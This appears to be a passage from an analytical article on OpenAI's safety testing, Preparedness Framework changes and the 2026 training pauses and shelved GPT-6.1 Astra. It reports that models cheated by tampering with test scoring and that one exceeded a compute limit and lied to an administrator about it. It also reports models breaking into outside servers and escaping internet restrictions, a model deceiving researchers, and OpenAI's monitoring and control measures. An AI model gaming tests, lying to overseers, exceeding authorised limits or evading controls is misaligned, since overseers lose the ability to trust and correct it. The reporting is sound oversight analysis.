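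Another complaint concerned fine-tuning. Someone who wants a biological weapon could train a model further on specialist data, so OpenAI had committed to testing such versions. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had done so only with older, less capable models. OpenAI replied that no standard requires such tests, and that it follows best practice and documents its methods openly. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

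City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports a stronger claim by some OpenAI researchers, that the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. That claim is overstated for o3. The model's system card (OpenAI, 2025) gives results from four sets of biology tests, including 350 questions about virology experiments and 108 about faulty laboratory protocols. OpenAI also tested a version trained not to refuse, so that refusals would not hide what the model knew. But this method cannot show what someone with specialist data could teach the model.

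### What METR and Apollo Research reported

METR, which grew out of the ARC team that tested GPT-4, tested how well o3 and the smaller o4-mini could work without human help. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR wrote that it did this "in a relatively short time" with only simple software for letting the models act, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. The All Global News version, *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, includes TechCrunch's later clarification that METR had not meant it had less time than for o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model.

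A short test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but it is weaker evidence that the model can't, because testers may not have found the right way to ask. After testing o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, METR reported that neither did better than the best public model it had evaluated, but that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

METR found a serious fault in o3. According to OpenAI, the model tried to cheat in about 1 percent of all attempts. On a task to make a GPU program run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by altering the timer. METR did not think o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk. It saw no sign that o3 was deliberately hiding its abilities, but warned that its tests might not have caught this.

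Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave a model 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 and later lied about it to an administrator. Apollo thought it unlikely that o3 or o4-mini would cause a catastrophe by scheming, but warned of smaller harms, such as a model covering up a mistake in its code. In its summary of this work, OpenAI did not say how long Apollo had the models. OpenAI also gave the American and British governments' AI institutes early access.

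Outside testers depend on AI companies for access, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies including OpenAI give it access and model usage, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. METR (2026) disclosed that when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

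### Testing an earlier version

Testers often work on a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. OpenAI then trains the model further, for instance to follow instructions better or use tools. This training can add an ability that testers never saw because the checkpoint kept misusing a tool that the finished model uses well. It can also add a fault, as in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o began flattering users because OpenAI had changed the rewards used in training. No test of the previous version could have revealed that fault.

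The Decoder reported that a former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the released model. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The company could support this claim by running the same tests on both and publishing both results.

OpenAI did only some of its o3 testing on the versions it planned to launch. It ran automated tests throughout training and again on those versions. It also offered them to outside assessors, though METR evaluated earlier ones. Testers looking for faults in how the models handled images received successive checkpoints, and OpenAI combined the results, so readers cannot tell whether the later versions were safer than the earlier ones.

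Testing checkpoints is still useful. METR wants more tests during development because testing a fully trained model gives only limited assurance that it is safe. The danger is that a company tests a checkpoint thoroughly and then assumes the results still hold after weeks or months of further training.

### Testing times by model

For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used an AI model to collect published testing times and spot-checked the results. The table combines some of these times with figures from other sources.

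| Model | Time | What the figure measures | Source and kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 6 months | OpenAI's safety research, testing and revisions | OpenAI's system card (company) |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 1 week | Framework tests on the launch version | The Washington Post (anonymous staff) |
| o1-preview and o1-mini, September 2024 | 6 and 12 days | METR's access before its tests ended | METR's report, via miclchen (outside tester) |
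| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 7 days | METR's access to an earlier checkpoint | OpenAI's system card, via miclchen (company) |
| o3, April 2025 | Under a week | Time given to some testers | Financial Times (staff and testers) |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | 15 days | METR's work on earlier checkpoints | OpenAI (company) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3 weeks | METR's evaluation | METR's report, via miclchen (outside tester) |
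| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 2 weeks | METR's evaluation | METR's report, via miclchen (outside tester) |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 8 days | Biology tests by the outside group SecureBio | OpenAI's system card, via miclchen (company) |

These figures do not all measure the same thing, so the table does not show that testing fell from six months to eight days. Days of access, for example, are not the same as days of work. METR said its o3 evaluation took three weeks, which matches OpenAI's figure of 15 days if OpenAI was counting working days.

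The METR rows are the most comparable, and they don't show a steady decline. METR had about a week with o1-preview and GPT-4.5, two or three weeks with o3, and three weeks with GPT-5. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said OpenAI's increased access had helped METR evaluate GPT-5 more meaningfully than past models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident in its results.

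The Financial Times was therefore right that some testers had far less time than GPT-4's testers, but much of that reduction had happened by 2024. Access then improved for at least one outside group, but three weeks is still short under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks. METR first received GPT-5 four weeks before its release, which would just meet that standard if it kept its access until launch day.

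### Deep research and GPT-4.1

OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, on 2 February 2025, but published the system card with the test results weeks later. OpenAI called the model behind the tool a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced, so by its own standards it should have published the results at launch.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). This reason is somewhat persuasive for catastrophic risks, because if a stronger model such as o1 had already passed the tests for help with weapons, a weaker one would probably pass too. It is less persuasive for ordinary faults such as false answers, which don't always become less common as models improve. In OpenAI's own tests, o3 gave false answers to 33 percent of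 questions about people, compared with 16 percent for o1.

The next day, OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". It listed six past examples, but the system cards for two of them, GPT-4o and deep research, had come out late. The promise also lets OpenAI decide which models count as frontier models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI and other companies had used technical definitions of the term to avoid publishing safety tests of powerful models.

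### The new Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, replaced the December 2023 version. It came out four days after the Financial Times report and one day before o3, the first model OpenAI released under it. OpenAI has since written a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for models subject to European law but still uses the Preparedness Framework.

The new version tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model has High capability if it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI will not release such a model until safeguards have "sufficiently" reduced that risk. A model has Critical capability if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat, and it needs safeguards even during development. Severe harm means much the same as catastrophic risk did in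 the first version, but OpenAI now specifies thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI had refused to release any model above medium risk but would now consider releasing high-risk ones. The old limit applied to a model's score after safeguards, so the change is smaller than it sounds. OpenAI has dropped that scoring method, which it calls flawed, and now assesses each safeguard separately. This is better because a model that refuses every test question looks harmless even if a jailbreak would extract the answers.

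OpenAI also dropped the persuasion category, the only one in which GPT-4o had scored above low. It argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It would rely instead on its Model Spec, investigations of misuse, and a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying.

Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings and other research institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that this ignored the danger persuasion poses to children and people living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights AI-manipulated content, asked whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". An anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the decision, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and is a much vaguer risk than help with a weapon.

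The researcher's argument works for mass propaganda, which depends on how people use a model after release. It works less well when the chatbot itself misleads the person using it, because a ban on campaigning doesn't help that person. Ten days after dropping the persuasion category, OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update that flattered its users. The old persuasion tests, which used political messages for GPT-4o, would probably have missed that fault, but the new framework didn't formally require anyone to look for anything like it.

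Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, though he was "overall happy" to see an update. The new version suggests such tests when OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, the files that would let anyone retrain it. This distinction is sensible as long as the weights are secure, but in 2024 Saunders told the Senate that hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4.

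Under the new framework, the chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision on a release, appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can act without it. OpenAI wrote that the group has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them, but the framework still sets no minimum testing period to guarantee time for either.

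The Preparedness team had also just lost its leader. The day before the new version came out, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela announced on LinkedIn that he had moved to a team working on healthcare three weeks earlier. OpenAI said it had spread preparedness work across several teams.

### Automated tests as a substitute for time

In the new framework, OpenAI said it was relying more on automated tests partly because it was releasing models faster. It runs a set of these tests on every model the framework covers, and each test has a preset score that signals the model may have become dangerous. Slower work, such as laboratory studies and attacks by human experts, happens periodically or when the Safety Advisory Group asks for it. If no automated test reaches its warning score, the group can recommend that OpenAI take no further action. OpenAI could therefore release a model after using only automated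 tests to check it for catastrophic risks.

One advantage of these tests is that OpenAI can repeat them on every checkpoint and on the version it launches, whereas it spent most of GPT-4's six months of testing on versions the public never used. OpenAI ran each of more than 100 hacking challenges 16 times on o3, far more attempts than people could supervise one by one in a week. For a danger that testers already understand, a few days of automated tests on the final model may be more useful than a month of expert work on an early one.

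But some of OpenAI's automated tests were becoming too easy. OpenAI wrote in the o3 system card that one biology test was nearing saturation, the point at which models score too well for the test to distinguish between them. Even GPT-4o beat the human average on the virology questions. OpenAI also thought its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Tests that older models already pass cannot show exactly when a new model gains that ability, so slower human studies would have added most at this stage.

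Automated scoring can also go wrong. When o3 tampered with a timer, it got an implausibly high score, and it could inflate its results on other tests by looking up answers online. Those errors make a model look more capable than it is, so they are unlikely to hide a danger. A model that underperforms on purpose would cause a more serious error, because it would look less capable than it is.

Better automation can catch some of this. By August 2025, METR was using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. METR said the review exposed many cases of cheating and helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. This method works only if the developer lets testers see the model's reasoning.

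OpenAI's defence therefore holds for known tests, which computers can repeat quickly. It is much weaker for dangers that nobody has yet written a test for, because people still need time to explore the model to find them.

### The clause about rivals

The new framework also lets OpenAI weaken its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached several conditions:

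- It must rigorously confirm that the other company has done this.
- It must judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to prove it.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the company was signalling that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure governed its decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, said "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

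The clause has a reasonable basis, because OpenAI protects fewer people by withholding a dangerous ability once anyone can get it elsewhere. But a second release, through a product as popular as ChatGPT, can still give that ability to many more people. OpenAI also judges most of the conditions itself, and the last one could require very little if the other company had almost no safeguards. The duty to announce any change is the most useful condition, because outsiders could hold OpenAI to it.

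OpenAI had good reason in April 2025 to think about competitors reaching dangerous capabilities first. By Epoch AI's index, it had lost first place in model quality in late March and did not regain it until June. It was also losing business customers to Anthropic. The new clause and the hurried testing of o3 are both consistent with concern about rivals.

But competition over model quality does not explain all the short tests. METR had only seven days with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, when OpenAI's o1 still ranked first. OpenAI was ahead again that July, when METR had three weeks with GPT-5.

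Companies that did not lead the market also tested quickly. METR did most of its work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week, according to miclchen. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and had not published a safety report by mid-April.

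## The training pause and shelved model of 2026

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's. That summer and autumn, OpenAI halted parts of its research several times for safety reasons and shelved a major model shortly before its planned launch. The table lists these events by the date they became public.

| Made public | What OpenAI stopped | Reason it gave | What followed |
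| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 July | Internal use of a model built for very long tasks | Unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed | OpenAI restored limited access |
| 7 August | Work on Astra, an unreleased model, that did not meet new security rules | Astra might be dangerously good at hacking | OpenAI still had many of these jobs on hold on 18 August; GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September |
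| 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The July incident and Astra | The pause lasted two weeks |
| 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Still on hold on 18 August |
| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short of safety standards | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| 23 October | Training and testing of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet | OpenAI resumed on 1 October |

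The first stop was small. Few employees had access to the model, so OpenAI could withdraw it, add safeguards and restore access, as the company described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The August stops, by contrast, delayed models that OpenAI meant to sell.

### The August pause

The main account of the pause, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), attributes it partly to a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers. The other cause it gives is early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the highest in the Preparedness Framework.

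A model is Critical in this category if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident.

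According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that it would slow its work on Astra because its framework requires safeguards even while a Critical model is being developed. OpenAI acted before it had confirmed that Astra was Critical, which was stricter than the rule literally required. The framework delayed the company's most advanced work in August 2026, though it had seemed like an afterthought to some staff when they tested GPT-4o in a week.

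During reinforcement learning, models often use tools to run code, so a capable model can do damage long before a customer uses it. OpenAI spent the two weeks strengthening its research systems, attacking them to find weaknesses, and extending its monitoring. It kept the largest run on hold while it trained smaller models to see how they behaved.

OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. It also said it was moving safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first. In 2024, by contrast, Kahn's sources said managers had routinely refused the Superalignment team extra compute. Heath (2026) also reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had shifted resources towards safety. Neither OpenAI nor Heath said how many chips or people moved.

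### What the 20 percent measures

OpenAI's new monitoring system uses detectors to check a model's internal activity at every token (a fragment of text) the model produces. The detectors pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. The system is meant to alert people within 30 minutes of flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

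OpenAI estimated the cost at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output, which happens during reinforcement learning and testing as well as when customers use a product. For every 100 units of compute that OpenAI spends producing monitored output, it spends about 20 more checking it. The share of OpenAI's total compute depends on how much it monitors:

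monitoring as a share of all compute = 0.2 × monitored inference as a share of all compute

In August, OpenAI required the monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or tests, and for every use of Astra with tools. Its current estimate was that monitoring added about 20 percent to the compute used for monitored inference, though it said the overhead varied substantially between training and testing jobs. If monitored inference took up a tenth of the company's compute, monitoring would take up 2 percent, but OpenAI has not published the real proportion. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI would not bill customers for the monitoring.

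The 2023 pledge was to use a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July of that year for research on aligning superintelligence. The monitoring figure is also a fifth, but of whatever OpenAI chooses to monitor, and it rises or falls with the amount of work the models do.

The monitoring might well use as much compute as OpenAI pledged. It would match the annual amount required under the more generous reading of the pledge if OpenAI monitored inference on the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips, or 6 percent of what Epoch AI estimates the company had at the end of 2025.

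The main obstacle to counting the monitoring compute toward the pledge is its purpose. OpenAI promised the compute for solving a research problem, whereas running a monitor on today's models is a security expense. A defender could answer that the Superalignment team had planned to search models automatically for bad behaviour, and that Astra's hacking may already be too advanced for most people to check. That is a fair argument for counting the research that produced the detectors, but not the compute OpenAI uses to run them every day. OpenAI did not mention the pledge in its August post, so it did not claim there that this compute counts.

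### Casar's letter

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to Altman on 10 August to ask about the Hugging Face incident and related security failures. OpenAI answered on 31 August, mostly by pointing him to material that it and others had already published. Two days later Casar (2026) called the answer insufficient and complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he wanted.

His most damaging point, citing the published investigations, was that OpenAI let the tests continue after its own security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July. If so, the alarms worked but OpenAI did not act on them in time. The August rule about pausing after 30 minutes addresses that failure, which suggests that OpenAI recognised it.

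Casar also criticised the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. OpenAI had chosen the investigators and given them six days of supervised access. They could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although the models had first got past OpenAI's internet restrictions on 26 May.

He listed questions that OpenAI had left open:

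- how it had classified the models under the Preparedness Framework, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test began
- whether staff had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, as some reports claimed
- how often in the past year a model in internal use had exceeded its authorised limits
- whether OpenAI would keep pursuing AI that improves itself before it could guarantee against a repeat

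No developer could honestly give the guarantee in the last question. The other questions have factual answers. The first matters most for judging the framework, because a rule that slowed Astra in August may have failed to restrain other models in July. OpenAI later told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report. Some of those cases may have been trivial, but the number supports Casar's suspicion that July was part of a wider pattern.

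### A second halt and GPT-6.1 Astra

The August pause did not keep GPT-6 Astra from customers for long. OpenAI launched it in early September, about a month after warning that it might be Critical. Two smaller models, Sol and Luna, followed later that month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

In the same month, an internal research model exploited a configuration error and briefly gained limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models, and resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. The halt lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), so it began around 20 September. KSL dates the incident to 2 September. If that date is correct, OpenAI waited more than two weeks before stopping.

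The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The company had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks done without human help. According to the Journal's account, as relayed by Gangwar, the model tried to deceive researchers during internal tests and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

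OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont called the decision a delay, but *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI would not release the model at all.

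After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI promised to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest known case of the company blocking a flagship model for those reasons. Public accounts do not show who made the decision or whether any executive resisted it.

Shelving the model hurt OpenAI less than the headlines implied. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only a few weeks, so customers still had a new flagship. OpenAI also appears to have released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, since Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) compares that model's prices and usage limits with its successor's. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days after the announcement, at prices 20 percent below GPT-6 Astra's. If OpenAI built it by correcting GPT-6.1, the shelving amounted to a delay of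 several weeks.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes Astra as the company's best model for the hardest projects. Astra is also one of the riskiest by OpenAI's own ratings: Critical for cyberattacks, High for biological and chemical weapons, and High for speeding up AI research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The smaller Sol is also rated Critical for cyberattacks. Three months earlier, OpenAI had suspended work on Astra because it might receive that rating. The release is consistent with the framework if the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI's leaders make that judgement themselves.

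OpenAI published the test results on launch day in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has a separate section on one form of deception. The public had waited twelve weeks for the GPT-4o results.

### New rules for training

On the day the shelving became public, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would become safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk that other dangerous industries use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and doubted that AI developers could yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Robinson, who resigned within days, wanted the company to learn from those same industries.

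OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models offline, and its systems automatically stop a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This does not include the time people need to notice a problem and decide to act, which was the slow part in June and July.

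### Assessors inside the company

Apollo Research, which had tested o3 for deception, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble had started much earlier in development. Apollo wanted outside testers to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

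*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Altman had promised this on 12 September, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. OpenAI announced the first four groups on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Group | What it will study | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
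| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, to monitor and correct training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

METR's assignment implies that by November OpenAI had started or finished a training run larger than any before it. It is unclear whether this was the run OpenAI paused in August.

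The assessors can see far more than METR could when it tested o3, but less than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of confidential material. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because OpenAI's worst known incidents of 2026 happened before any release.

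Other terms protect the assessors' independence. Transluce will disclose what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive its full, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes to that committee, but its terms give it no power to stop a training run or a launch. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work. Apollo says OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

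Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's pledge. He thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work than independent assessment, and noted that some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. His criticism of the access is well founded, since Transluce says much the same about its own access. None of the groups had reported results by early December, so it is too soon to know how much the restrictions will matter.

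### Why OpenAI stopped

The dates mostly support OpenAI's own explanation of the events in August. On 18 August, OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense. If the pause had ended by then, it began no later than 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra and before Casar's first letter. In that case, the Hugging Face incident is the most likely cause of the pause, while the evidence about Astra helps explain why the largest run stayed on hold.

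New laws may have made it harder for OpenAI to ignore its own rules. In May OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's AI safety law and the European code of practice. California's law, in force since January, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Before then, OpenAI mainly risked embarrassment if it broke its own rules. But the law had applied for seven months before the August pause, so it probably shaped OpenAI's response to the incident more than it prompted that response.

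There is direct evidence that the federal government pressed OpenAI, but over other steps. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. The news about GPT-6.1 Astra came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. That timing looks convenient for OpenAI, but the Journal broke the story, so the company may not have chosen the date. According to Mowshowitz, by November OpenAI was describing the outside assessments as fulfilling commitments it had made under a White House accord.

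Public pressure peaked too late to explain the training pause in August. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), published on 11 September, described viral warnings from former researchers and a series of resignations. These could easily have influenced the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra later that month. At a staff meeting, Altman had also discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with competitors.

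Siddiqui also reported that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because it was so short of compute. A company short of compute gives up less by pausing a training run, since it can use the chips to serve customers. But Siddiqui attributed the shortage to demand for Astra, which went on sale only after the August pause. OpenAI had also just added monitoring that used more compute.

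The planned share sale could have pushed OpenAI toward caution or away from it. A company preparing to list its shares must disclose serious risks, and investors dislike scandals. But investors also like growth, which a training pause threatens. Altman cited safety when he ruled out a 2026 listing, but that shows safety affecting the sale, not the reverse. No public evidence ties the sale to the pause or to GPT-6.1 Astra.

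### Incidents or a comfortable lead

The timing of OpenAI's most expensive safety steps fits pressure from incidents better than it fits a market leader using spare resources. In 2026, while Anthropic was earning more, OpenAI stopped training models it planned to sell, took on a continuing monitoring cost and withheld a major upgrade. The largest known stops also followed specific failures or alarming test results. If OpenAI's lead had funded its caution, the most expensive steps should have come in 2023, when GPT-4 had no equal. OpenAI did spend months testing GPT-4 before launch, a longer delay than any in 2026, but few customers were waiting for that model and no rival was close.

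Anthropic, now the revenue leader, said it did not need to slow down, according to Constantin. This is weak evidence that market leaders do not pause, because Anthropic's models had not broken into Hugging Face, which was OpenAI's main reason for stopping. Anthropic may have had better safeguards or been less cautious.

In a post summarised by *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI leaders Altman and Brockman wrote that pausing had put the company at a competitive disadvantage and that a developer holding back alone could fall behind. They wanted all leading developers to prove that their safeguards worked before passing agreed thresholds. OpenAI has also promised to support international standards on when development should slow or stop. Such rules would improve safety if they worked, and would also spare OpenAI from being the only company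 to pause.

Competition also encouraged some safety measures. Altman promised to admit outside assessors after Anthropic had done so. A company that has lost its lead may copy a competitor's safety measures to keep the trust of customers and governments.

The 2026 episode cannot settle the question because too much else had changed since 2023. No OpenAI model in 2023 could have broken into another company's servers, so nobody knows how the company would have responded to such a break-in while it led the market. It also had more money and chips in 2026 than ever before, so in absolute terms it could pause for two weeks more easily than in 2023.

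Outsiders also know about these stops mainly because OpenAI announced them or a newspaper found out. OpenAI may have held back models in 2023 or 2024 without announcing it, when no public incident forced it to explain itself. Internal records of its release decisions from those years would be better evidence than another pause in 2026, because they would show how often safety staff asked for a delay while OpenAI was ahead, and how often they got one.
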